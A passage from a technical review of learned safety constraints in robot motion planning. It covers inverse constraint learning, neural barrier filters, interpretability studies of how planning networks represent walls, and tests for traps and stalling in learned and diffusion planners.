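This inference requires a correct model of what the demonstrator wanted. If the driver took the detour for the view, the program would infer an obstacle that isn't there. Even with a correct model, many maps usually fit the demonstration. A detour around one side of a box shows where that side is, but not how far the box extends behind it. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) points out that infinitely many constraints can often explain the same demonstration. The robot in that paper keeps a probability distribution over the possible constraints and updates it with what it finds on the way.

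More recent methods, known as inverse constraint learning, replace the grid of cells with a neural network. They alternate between training a planner and training a classifier. The planner learns to earn as much reward as it can while respecting the current estimate of the constraint. The classifier then learns to output high values in states the planner visits and low values in states the demonstrators visit, and its output becomes the new estimate. States with high rewards that no demonstrator enters gradually become forbidden.

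Qadri and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, this procedure finds the backward reachable tube rather than the obstacle. A safe driver is never 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, because a driver in that state would crash. A driver who avoids only the wall therefore has exactly the same available routes, and the same best route, as one who avoids the whole tube, so we can't tell from demonstrations which constraint the driver had in mind.

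The second half of the proof shows which one the classifier learns. With enough data, the best classifier outputs:

c(s) = log(ρ_planner(s)/ρ_expert(s))

Here ρ is how often the planner or the expert visits state s. In the first round the planner has no constraint, and the proof assumes that it behaves randomly enough to visit every state sometimes, and that the expert does the same outside the tube. The expert never visits states inside the tube, so c is infinite there and finite everywhere else.

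The assumption about the expert is demanding because any safe state that the demonstrators do not visit also looks forbidden. In a simple simulation by Yang and Sibai, a robot repeatedly drove past a round obstacle. Their network correctly marked the obstacle as forbidden, but also marked distant empty space where no demonstrator had gone. Demonstrations of many different tasks help by covering more of the space.

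### Agile and sluggish cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on the agile and sluggish simulated cars mentioned earlier. Each car's speed is 0.6 forward plus a commanded speed, which can be negative. The agile car's command can be as low as −1.5, so it can reverse at up to 0.9. The sluggish car's command can be no lower than −0.7, so it can reverse at up to 0.1. A disturbance can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car can back away against this push when it is close to the obstacle and facing it, but the sluggish car cannot.

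Qadri and colleagues collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals around a round obstacle of radius 1, and trained one constraint network for each car. They then compared the networks with tubes that a conventional solver computed on a grid of 8 million cells. The agile car's network learned a region close to the obstacle, while the sluggish car's network learned a larger region that resembled its larger tube. The match was approximate, and they attribute the errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations did not cover. They also suggest that earlier researchers mistook the learned region for the obstacle because many had used agile robots, for which the two are nearly the same.

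This matters when someone wants to reuse a learned constraint on another vehicle. Suppose an engineer trains a new planner for the sluggish car and requires its whole path to stay out of the agile car's region. This works well in the ideal case, where that region is just the obstacle, because a planner that must always avoid the obstacle has to learn to stay out of the sluggish car's tube. If the agile car is instead given the sluggish car's region, that region is too large, and the agile car avoids places where it could drive safely.

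Qadri and colleagues also expect a sluggish car to be too cautious when it borrows the region of a moderately agile one, but this contradicts their own assumptions. They assume that the moderate car's tube lies inside the sluggish car's tube, so the borrowed region rules out nothing that the sluggish car's own tube doesn't already rule out.

A one-step filter may behave differently, but this is an inference from the definitions that Qadri and colleagues did not test. Suppose the filter on the sluggish car checks only whether the next state lies in the agile car's region. The filter would not stop the sluggish car from entering its own tube. By the time a proposed action would take the sluggish car into the agile car's region, it may have no action left that avoids the obstacle.

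In the braking example, a forbidden region learned from a car that brakes at 5 m/s² begins 10 m from the wall when the car is travelling at 10 m/s. If a car with half the braking power uses that region, the filter applies the brakes at 10 m, but this car needs 20 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 7 m/s. The same learned region can therefore be safe as a constraint on a whole path but unsafe as a check on the next step. Using a region learned from the car with weaker brakes on the car with stronger brakes is safe in theory, because the second car can do everything the first can, but it will brake earlier than necessary.

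To recover the obstacle itself, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a region from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all the vehicles avoid. Somebody would still have to compute the tube for each new vehicle.

### Barriers trained on inferred labels

An inferred constraint can also provide labels for training a neural barrier. Yang and Sibai use inverse constraint learning to infer which states are unsafe. They then generate new runs with a controller that ignores safety, label every state in those runs, and train a barrier on the labeled states. Because the inferred region approximates the tube, these labels are in principle better suited to training a barrier than labels that record only contact.

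To measure how much the inference hurts performance, they trained a second barrier on the same kind of data with true labels. The table shows the percentage of runs that entered the forbidden region and the percentage that reached the goal safely.

| Simulated task | Violations, inferred labels | Violations, true labels | Successes, inferred labels | Successes, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
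| Point robot, round obstacle | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at fixed speed, square obstacle | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor near the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

On the first three tasks, the inferred labels worked nearly as well as the true ones. Yang and Sibai call the overall performance comparable, but that is generous for the quadrotor, which hit the ground about eleven times as often with inferred labels. The quadrotor is also the most complicated of the four systems, with six state variables, and had only 60 demonstration flights. Two older methods that learn barriers from demonstrations did far worse on it, with violations in 66% and 75% of runs.

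Part of the gap arose because Yang and Sibai, to save time, searched a coarse grid of actions instead of retraining the barrier after each new guess at the constraint. Without this shortcut, violations fell to 9.3%, still six times the rate with true labels. The results also depend heavily on the threshold above which the constraint network's output counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai chose a threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 for each task, and recommend trying several values on validation data. Someone who learned the constraint from demonstrations because nobody could define the failure would still need a way to recognise failures when choosing the threshold.

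## Finding the forbidden region inside a trained network

A planner trained only on rewards outputs actions but no safety value that an engineer can check. If it represents the forbidden region at all, it does so in its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Finding such a representation would be encouraging, because a network that represents a passage as closed can use that fact when given a new goal.

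### Reading, removing and rewriting activations

Researchers usually start with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some fact from the activations. If a probe can predict which squares of a floor are blocked, then the activations contain that information. But the input image contains it too, and the probe may be working out the answer itself, so careful researchers train a second probe on the raw input and compare the two. A probe can also fail, and would probably fail on the filter whose latent state did not register where a block was. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the planner uses the information. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot models, notes that showing this requires an intervention.

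Ablation means removing part of the network's activity, often by setting it to zero, and measuring how much worse the planner performs. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) found that visual navigation agents encode which nearby locations they can reach, and that masking critical individual neurons greatly changed the agents' behaviour. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) disturbed the most informative dimensions of a maze agent's activity, which made its navigation much worse. A drop in performance shows that the planner needs the affected activity, but not whether the agent has lost track of the obstacles, the goal or its own position.

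The most informative test is to change the activations to what they would be if an open passage were closed, then check whether the planner takes the detour. The planner is unlikely to take that specific route by accident.

### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a learned planner handles walls. The network it studies plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent on a grid pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before the failure is obvious. The network learned by trial and error on 900,000 levels, with no planning program built in.

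The network has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers with one cell per square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, store future moves. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square and another box down across it later.

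The network extends its plan using kernels, 3×3 grids of weights that determine how a cell's new value depends on its neighbours' old values. It first activates a few squares next to the boxes and targets. In a "box right" channel, one kernel then activates the square to the right of an active one, and another activates the square to its left. Paths therefore grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Other kernels make turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it.

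Walls stop a path by adding negative values to the path channels, which cancel the activity that would otherwise spread into the walls. The kernels that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it. In a simplified example, four open squares lead from a box to a wall. Each open square starts at 1, and the wall stays at −3. At every update, each open square takes the average of its own value and that of the next square towards the wall.

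| Updates | Box's square | Second square | Third square | Square next to the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.75 | −2.75 |
| 6 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −2.6 | −2.9 |

After six updates, the plan to push the box this way has a negative value even at the box. The real network has different weights but prunes dead ends the same way. On one 20×20 level, a path growing backward from the target went straight past a junction, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. Negative values spread back from there and weakened the path at the junction. A side branch then grew until it met the path coming from the box.

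When several routes remain, the channels for different directions inhibit each other at each square, and the strongest suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, and the one with slightly stronger activation suppressed the other within two moves. When they set the kernels linking the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

### Testing the mechanism

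To test the role of the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' stored values from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from its current observation. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Part of that gap could come from erasing more channels, so they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which still reduced the share of levels solved by 41.3%.

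They then rewrote activations in 10,000 situations to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take.

| What they changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Channels for the next action, across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
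| Directions found by a probe, box moves | 82.5% |
| Directions found by a probe, agent moves | 20.7% |

The agent's path channels score low partly because they only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was. The probes do worse than the channels they were meant to detect because, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

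The test most relevant to forbidden regions changed the negative values at walls to positive ones. On the level with the dead end, the network then planned a route straight through the wall. The test was repeated in situations from 512 levels where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the square positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions, such as competition between directions. This is good evidence that negative values at walls cause the pruning, at least for moves further ahead.

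Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers repair a failure. The network was trained on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. It solved the dead-end level at 20×20 but not at 30×30. After they multiplied the weights that update its stored activity by a constant, it solved a 40×40 version. The main text gives this constant as 1.4, but according to the appendix, 1.2 solved the level and 1.4 left the network stuck in a loop on the same board, so 1.2 is probably correct. The network's last stage only accepts 10×10 boards, so for larger ones they replaced it with a small probe that chooses the next action.

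The same structures appeared in four more separately trained networks. The account is incomplete, because 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning and nobody knows what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

### How inhibition differs from repulsion

A wall in this network and an obstacle in a repulsive field both make a negative contribution. Khatib's force depends on a robot's distance from the obstacle, so it acts even on a robot that is driving past. In the Sokoban network, the negative value travels along paths that lead into the wall, and a path that runs beside the wall can keep its full strength. The negative values from two door posts therefore needn't combine to close the doorway between them, and a dead end that would trap a robot in a repulsive field causes the network to search for another route.

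Inhibition takes time to travel because each kernel moves it only one square, whereas a repulsive force is available immediately. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) measured this delay in a network with the same architecture. In the test levels, the obvious first push would seal off a corridor that had another box at its far end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three extra steps of computation before its first move to solve at least half. Without enough time, it made the irreversible push before its plan had reached back from the end of the corridor.

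Inhibition also provides no clearance, so the planner does not prefer a path down the middle of the room to one that touches a wall. This is fine on a grid, but a robot whose position estimate is off by 10 cm could hit the wall.

Sokoban also provides limited evidence about prohibitions because its walls are impossible to cross, so the network never gains anything by planning through one. A delivery robot could physically take a shortcut through a closed aisle, and its network might learn to represent that aisle quite differently, for example as a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh.

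Taufeeque and colleagues also did not test whether the inhibition holds for unfamiliar walls. The negative values start from the colours that mark walls in the network's input. A new kind of obstacle with a different colour might produce no negative value, and the kernels would then extend a path through it. They mention that slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, for no reason they can identify. This is a reason to measure how often the inhibition fails, though it doesn't prove that it does.

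### Changing the walls, or only the plan

Bush and colleagues offer some evidence on changed layouts. Their probes use the 32 numbers that a layer holds for one square to predict whether the agent will ever push a box off that square, and in which direction. Similar probes predict the agent's own moves. Both sets did far better than probes trained on the board itself. In five hand-made levels, the researchers added a wall across the planned route after the first move, and each time the decoded plan changed to go around it. In five others, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the plan changed in only three. Missing a new opening is the safer error because it wastes time rather than risking a collision. But the levels were chosen as illustrations, so the results don't provide a failure rate.

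Bush and colleagues also came close to writing a forbidden region into the network by hand. In 200 levels with a short route and a long one, they took the probe's direction for "the agent will never step here" and added it to the network's activations at squares on the short route. They also added a nudge towards the start of the long route. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time, even though no wall blocked the short one. For routes along which the agent pushes a box, the method worked 80.6% of the time. Random changes of similar size succeeded 27.8% of the time for agent routes and 4.1% for box routes. So this network can plan around a boundary that isn't on the board, although about one attempt in five failed for boxes, even in levels designed to have a convenient detour.

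### Mazes stored as open passages

A network may represent what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied two transformers, the type of network behind language models, that solve mazes written as text listing which neighbouring cells connect. To separate the overlapping signals in the activations, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. One transformer represented each open connection with a single feature, and the other used a pair of features. In both, a wall appears as the absence of a connection.

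Spies and colleagues then switched these features on and off. Switching one on to make the model route its path through a wall worked more often than switching one off to close an open passage. For one of the two models, this comparison means little because every test of closing a passage required a longer maze description than the model could handle. If the pattern holds elsewhere, it would be a concern for safety, because a prohibition has to close a passage.

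A network can also represent goals and walls at least partly separately. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a pattern of activity associated with a piece of cheese that the network had learned to seek. Subtracting the pattern made the network ignore the cheese. The pattern from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. These transfer results are qualitative, but they suggest that the pattern depends on where the cheese is and not on the walls. Such separation is desirable for a constraint that must survive a change of goal.

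### A taxi that loses its place

A model can produce good routes while apparently having a very poor map of the streets. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its start, destination and turns so far. The most accurate model, trained on random walks through the streets, chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes looked little like the real one, and the models broke down when forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned a coherent map.

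That conclusion now needs revising for the random-walk model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found a highly accurate map inside it. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy. For 99.4% of intersections, the internal code specified exactly which moves were legal. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection near its destination, the model's next move was usually correct for the new position.

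The model makes illegal turns because it confuses the current intersection with another. It stores the codes for 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activations, so the codes overlap. Training included almost no situations that were both late in a ride and far from the destination. In those situations, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and noise can activate the code for another. If that other intersection has a street going north and the current one doesn't, the model may make an illegal turn north. Most mix-ups don't cause illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar codes.

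The detour test makes these conditions common. At each step, with 75% probability, it replaces the model's choice with the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The model made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides in this test. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the signal for the true position, the share of successful detour rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. That supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed.

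A perfect internal record of what is forbidden is therefore not enough, just as a safety filter with a perfect boundary fails if its position estimate is stale. The detours also resemble a filter's overrides, though they are far more aggressive. Each override moves the planner off the path it would have chosen, possibly into states where it tracks its position less well.

The original criticism still seems right for models that saw only efficient routes. Beckmann and colleagues examined a model of the same size trained on slightly varied shortest paths. They could reliably identify only 17.1% of intersections from its activations, and the model completed 0.2% of the detour rides. Demonstrations by competent drivers resemble shortest paths more than random walks, so a planner that imitates them could drive well for a long time without learning which streets are closed.

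### Where newer planners encode obstacles

Some recent planners encode obstacles in a learned distance. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network so that the distance between two states reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other. If a wall separates the agent from a goal a metre away, this distance is still large, so moving downhill in it should lead the agent around the wall, as in a navigation function. The paper tested this in a simulated maze, on pairs of positions where heading straight for the goal conflicts with the shortest route. The downhill direction matched a best first move for 70.9% of these pairs, so the learned distance does not offer the guarantee that a navigation function does.

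Other systems keep the obstacles' geometry in a separate component. *DeRep* (2026) trains an encoder on depth images, freezes it, and then trains a flying robot's policy on its output. Policy training included no tilted or U-shaped obstacles, but in simulation, policies with pretrained encoders handled them better than a policy trained entirely from scratch. The frozen encoder's representation is convenient to inspect because later training can't change it.

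In large models that follow spoken or written instructions, researchers have studied landmarks and movements more than obstacles. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) blurred parts of the camera image at 200 decision points and recorded how much the chosen route changed. In four models, 48% to 66% of the most influential pixels fell inside regions that people had marked as important. The rest fell on things that people considered irrelevant, so a correct turn is weak evidence that the model relied on the right object.

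Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, both read and constrained activations in models that turn images and instructions into robot arm movements. They found that simple probes could read the arm's position accurately. Suppose a probe predicts that the arm will lift an object 14 cm and the limit is 10 cm. Their controller makes the smallest change to the activations that lowers the prediction to 10 cm. The calculation has the same form as the barrier filter's correction, applied to activations instead of velocity.

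With this method, a real robot asked to put something in a blender picked a banana over a metal fork in all 50 trials, compared with 52% of trials without it. Adding a written instruction gave 40%. For a mug of coffee, the share of grasps by the handle instead of the rim rose from 14% to 74%, so about a quarter of grasps still put a finger in the coffee. The mathematical guarantee covers only the probe's prediction, not what the arm does, and Buurmeijer and colleagues state that the method doesn't guarantee safety. Clipping the commanded motion also worked well for the height limits, and it requires no access to the network's interior. Changing activations is more useful for a rule like "no metal in the blender", which has no simple formula in terms of the arm's position.

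## Testing learned planners for traps and stalling

Activations can show how a planner represents obstacles, but engineers have to run the planner to find out whether it gets stuck. A success rate alone isn't enough to determine this. *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors* (2026) compared four navigation methods in simulation. In one set of 25 tasks, two of the methods each reached the goal 10 times. One of them collided in the other 15 tasks, so it needs better avoidance. The other, which used a barrier, never collided, but it deadlocked in 12 tasks and ran out of time in three, so it needs a way around obstacles.

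### Four layouts

The faults of repulsive fields and barrier filters suggest four test layouts. Each must contain a route the robot can physically follow, because stopping is correct when no such route exists.

One test places a U-shaped obstacle between the robot and the goal, with its open side facing the robot. A robot that enters must temporarily move away from the goal to get out. *DPNet* (2026), a study of drone navigation, mixes dead ends with passages open at the far end. Without the open passages, a planner could do well by never entering a recess. In the harder simulated scenes, one existing planner succeeded in 47 of 100 trials. *DR. Nav* (2025) tests robots in existing dead ends around buildings, formed by elevators, loading docks and parked cars.

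In the symmetric layout, a round obstacle stands directly between the robot and the goal. The robot starts on the centre line in one run, and 1 mm, 1 cm and 10 cm to one side of it in the others. Even an exact barrier filter can stop a robot on the centre line. If the robot gets around the obstacle from every off-centre start, and only takes longer when it starts closer to the line, it is passing a saddle. A robot that stops from all the off-centre starts as well is in a trap, which a slightly flattened learned boundary could cause.

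In the doorway layout, the tester narrows the opening until the robot no longer goes through. Two openings in a row make a better test than one. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a planner trained by reinforcement learning that passed the first gap in a real room and got stuck at the second. The test should also continue beyond the door. In *LIVIN* (2026), a benchmark of simulated homes, the language model GPT-6 Astra directed a robot that could not get through a narrow passage with its usual learned controller. Switching to an obstacle-avoidance controller got it through, but the robot often walked sideways, so its camera no longer pointed in the direction of travel, which may confuse later turns.

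Corridor tests need to cover several speeds, since the oscillation on CARMEL depended on speed as well as width. They can also reveal weaknesses in planners that do well in open spaces. In *SaferPath* (2026), every unmodified visual navigation method failed in narrow, irregular indoor corridors. Adding a controller with safety constraints made the same methods succeed much more often, with fewer collisions.

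A conventional planner with a full map can help confirm that a route exists, but if it fails to find one, a route may still exist. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested vehicles in 180 unfamiliar dead ends, repeated over five random generations. A widely used planner for car-like robots failed in narrow dead ends because its grid was too coarse and its margin around the vehicle too wide to represent the back-and-forth turns needed to get out.

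### What the measurements mean

The tester records four measures. The goal rate is the share of runs that reach the goal, with or without a collision. The collision-free rate is the share of runs without a collision, whether or not they reach the goal. The intervention rate is the share of steps on which the filter changes the action. The tester also counts reversals, which are switches between approaching the goal and moving away from it, including those made by a robot driving in circles.

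| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Few goals, few collisions, frequent interventions | The planner keeps proposing moves that the filter blocks, and the robot rests against the boundary |
| Few goals, few collisions, rare interventions | The planner itself has stopped, perhaps because its goal and avoidance terms cancel |
| Few goals, few collisions, many reversals | The robot is oscillating or circling |
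| Many goals, many collisions, rare interventions | The filter does not recognise the danger |
| Many goals, many collisions, frequent interventions | The filter recognises the danger, but its corrections are too weak or too late |
| Few goals, many collisions | The boundary is probably wrong for these obstacles or states |

Some reversals are necessary. A robot leaving a U-shaped obstacle has to turn away from the goal at least once, and a car in a tight dead end may have to reverse several times. The number of reversals is therefore informative only when compared with the number on a successful route.

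Gu and colleagues also ran the planner from their two-gap test on 100 difficult simulated maps, where it reached the goal in 71% of runs, collided in 8% and ran out of time in 21%. They then gave the planner intermediate goals without retraining it. The program that chooses these goals groups laser readings that are too close together for the robot to pass between, finds the group blocking the way to the final goal, and favours intermediate goals near whichever end of that group requires the smaller detour. Success rose to 86% and timeouts fell to 4.5% because the planner stalled less often, but collisions stayed about the same, at 9.5%.

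It also helps if a planner can report why it stopped. The planner in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) imposes a learned barrier at every step of a plan inside a world model. It improves a starting plan until the plan meets every constraint in the model, or it reports that it found no feasible plan nearby. The result depends on the starting plan. On two simulated navigation tasks, the planner was much less safe when it started only from its previous plan than when it could also start from a plan found by random sampling. A report of failure therefore doesn't show that no safe plan exists, and testers should try several starting plans.

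### A robot arm and one fixed obstacle

Ravula and Ramesh compared a collision classifier with a learned barrier, measuring goals reached, collisions and interventions separately. A Franka Panda, a seven-joint robot arm, had to move its hand to a target without touching a cylinder. An encoder compresses the joint angles and the hand's position into a latent state of seven numbers. The planner repeatedly adjusts these numbers to bring the predicted hand position closer to the target. After each adjustment, a decoder converts the numbers into joint angles, and the sequence of these angles is the planned path. Planning stops when the predicted hand position is within 10 mm of the target, or after 300 adjustments.

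With the barrier, the program first computes each adjustment without accounting for the obstacle. A filter then corrects the adjustment if it would lower the barrier's value by more than a fraction α. After a correction, the program also clears the optimiser's stored momentum, which would otherwise counteract the correction in later steps.

A separate geometric simulator checks every finished path. It models the arm's links as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, and computes their exact distance from the obstacle. A path succeeds only if it ends within 10 mm of the target and the arm doesn't touch the obstacle at any point along it. Without this check, a path that hit the obstacle because of an error in the learned barrier would count as safe.

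Each setting was run on 500 scenarios. Ravula and Ramesh publish the success, goal and collision-free rates, and subtracting them gives the three kinds of failure in this table.

| Method | Success | Reached target but collided | No collision but fell short | Collided and fell short | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 63.6% | 15.8% | 4.6% | 16.0% | – |
| Barrier, α = 0 | 46.8% | 9.6% | 41.4% | 2.2% | 90.8% |
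| Barrier, α = 0.05 | 74.4% | 11.8% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 67.0% |
| Barrier, α = 0.20 | 75.6% | 15.8% | 6.4% | 2.2% | 37.9% |
| Barrier, α = 1 | 58.0% | 41.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 19.7% |

With α = 0, the barrier's value must not fall, so the program corrects nearly every step and the arm often stops short of the target. With α = 1, the arm nearly always reaches it, but about two plans in five collide on the way. The correction treats the barrier as a straight slope, so it is inaccurate for large steps.

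The barrier's best success rate was 12 percentage points higher than the best of 35 classifier settings, but both methods had the same share of plans that reached the target through a collision. Nearly all of the barrier's advantage came from reducing the share of plans that both collided and fell short of the target, from 16.0% to 2.2%. This fits Ravula and Ramesh's explanation that the classifier's abrupt slope traps the planner at or inside the obstacle. The barrier mainly reduced this trapping, and 18% of its plans still collided.

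The success rate is highest at α = 0.20, but a lower α is better when avoiding collisions is a priority. Reducing α to 0.05 lowers the collision rate from 18% to 13% and lowers success by only 1.2 points, which is within the noise for 500 scenarios. Even at α = 0, the collision rate is about 12%, so no value of α makes this barrier a reliable constraint. One reason is that the decoder can turn a latent step that looks safe into an unsafe joint movement.

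### Why random obstacles defeated the barrier

A second barrier took the obstacle's position as an input and handled four known positions. It succeeded in 83.8% of scenarios at α = 0.10, with collisions in about 10%. Ravula and Ramesh think training on several positions produced a smoother barrier, though some of the positions may also have been easier.

A third barrier also received the obstacle's height and radius, and the obstacles varied at random. Its best setting succeeded 33.0% of the time, and 60% of plans at that setting collided. The original classifier planner had succeeded in 70.5% of 1,000 random scenarios under matching conditions, so the barrier did less than half as well as the method it was meant to replace. The earlier comparison had also favored the barrier in one respect, because both methods used the small step size that the barrier's correction needs and neither used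 the original planner's automatic weighting.

Ravula and Ramesh give two causes. First, they consider the 15,000 scenarios that supplied the barrier's training steps too few, because the barrier now had eleven inputs and had to represent obstacles of many sizes. Second, the states met in use differ from those seen in training (distribution shift), because the training steps came from a planner that ignored obstacles and the corrected planner goes to different places. In use, the barrier's average value before correction was −0.28, which is on the unsafe side.

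The barrier condition does little to correct a state that is already unsafe. With α = 0.05, the next value must be at least 0.95 times the current one, so a state at +0.28 can fall no lower than +0.266, which keeps it safe. A state at −0.28 has to rise only to −0.266. At this minimum rate, the value takes about 14 steps to get halfway to zero, and the condition never requires it to reach zero. A larger α requires faster recovery from unsafe states but also lets safe states approach the boundary faster. Recovery also comes too late for this planner, because every latent state becomes a point on the path and a single collision makes the plan fail.

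The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The original classifier took the same eleven inputs, so the number of inputs can't be the whole explanation. Distribution shift can't be the whole explanation either, because the two more successful barriers also trained on steps from a planner that ignored obstacles. Ravula and Ramesh propose retraining the barrier on new steps collected from the corrected planner, which would directly test the effect of distribution shift.

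### How constraints trap a diffusion planner

A diffusion planner generates a whole path at once. During training, a network learns to remove random noise added to example paths. To plan, the network starts with randomly scattered points and removes a little noise at a time until they form a path from start to goal. Nothing in this process keeps the path out of a forbidden region that was absent from the examples.

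Applying a barrier filter to every point at every denoising step can keep the points out of obstacles, but it can also trap them. Suppose an obstacle with a radius of 1 m is centred at (0, 0), and the finished path should run below it. One point starts at (0, 2), and the network moves it toward (0, −1.5). Without a filter, the point would pass through the obstacle, which would be harmless because the robot follows only the finished path. With a filter, the point stops at (0, 1), just as a filtered robot would. If its neighbours started elsewhere and reached their places below the obstacle, the path has a jump of about 2.5 m that no robot could follow, even though every point is safe. A point that starts slightly to one side would slide around the obstacle, but it may run out of denoising steps before it reaches its place.

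Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) recognised this problem in *SafeDiffuser* and offered three versions of their planner. The "robust" version applies the full barrier condition from the start and is the most exposed to traps. The "relaxed" version lets points break the condition with a penalty, and gradually removes this allowance. The "time-varying" version starts with a boundary loose enough to accept the initial noise and tightens it to the real one by the end. In their maze tests, all three versions satisfied the constraints to within rounding error. The paper uses example paths to illustrate the escape from traps.

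*SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) later measured how often traps occur by rerunning these planners 100 times each in a maze with two forbidden areas. It counted a trap whenever two neighbouring points on the finished path were further apart than a set threshold.

| Planner | Lowest barrier value | Paths with a trap | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion without constraints | −0.825 | 0% | 1.57 |
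| SafeDiffuser, robust | 0.010 | 100% | 1.44 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.010 | 72% | 1.44 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | −0.003 | 69% | 1.51 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.010 | 0% | 1.63 |

Loosening the constraint at first therefore helped, but most paths still had a trap. These figures come from Yang and colleagues, who developed a competing method and used a broader definition of a trap. The original definition counted a jump only if the point lay exactly on the boundary. They dropped that condition because points can also get stuck a short distance from the boundary. The task score fell by less than a tenth when every path contained a trap, so it barely reflects the problem.

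SafeFlowMatcher first generates a path with no constraints and then corrects it. It uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise toward a path. The change of network alone doesn't explain the improvement, because when Yang and colleagues constrained the same network from the start, between 12% and 100% of paths had traps, depending on the version of the constraint.

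### Constraints added only at test time

*ASAP* (Huang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) enforces constraints that the network never saw in training, and needs only a few generation steps or even one. Such large steps are a problem for an ordinary barrier condition, which limits how fast a point approaches the boundary at the start of a step but not where the point ends up. ASAP instead constrains the signed distance at the end of each step. The required minimum starts below zero and rises to zero by the last step. If a point would end 0.3 m inside an obstacle and the current minimum is −0.1 m, ASAP moves it 0.2 m toward the nearest edge. Signed distance changes by one metre for every metre moved in that direction, so the correction is exact however large the step.

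In simulation, Huang and colleagues added two new obstacles to a maze and tightened the joint limits of an arm that stacks blocks. ASAP violated no constraints in either task. It planned a maze path in 0.06 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for SafeDiffuser, and both had an average score of 1.46. For the arm, ASAP took 0.10 seconds and SafeDiffuser took 69. They also had a real arm hand over an ice cream while avoiding a juicer that was not in its demonstrations. ASAP's plans had no violations in 20 trials and took 0.04 seconds each, compared with 13 seconds for SafeDiffuser. To protect the hardware, the researchers removed the juicer during potentially unsafe runs and computed the distance to its known shape.

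This guarantee requires an accurate signed distance, so someone must still supply the obstacle's shape. Huang and colleagues add a margin for errors in that distance, so the guarantee still holds if the error stays below a known bound.

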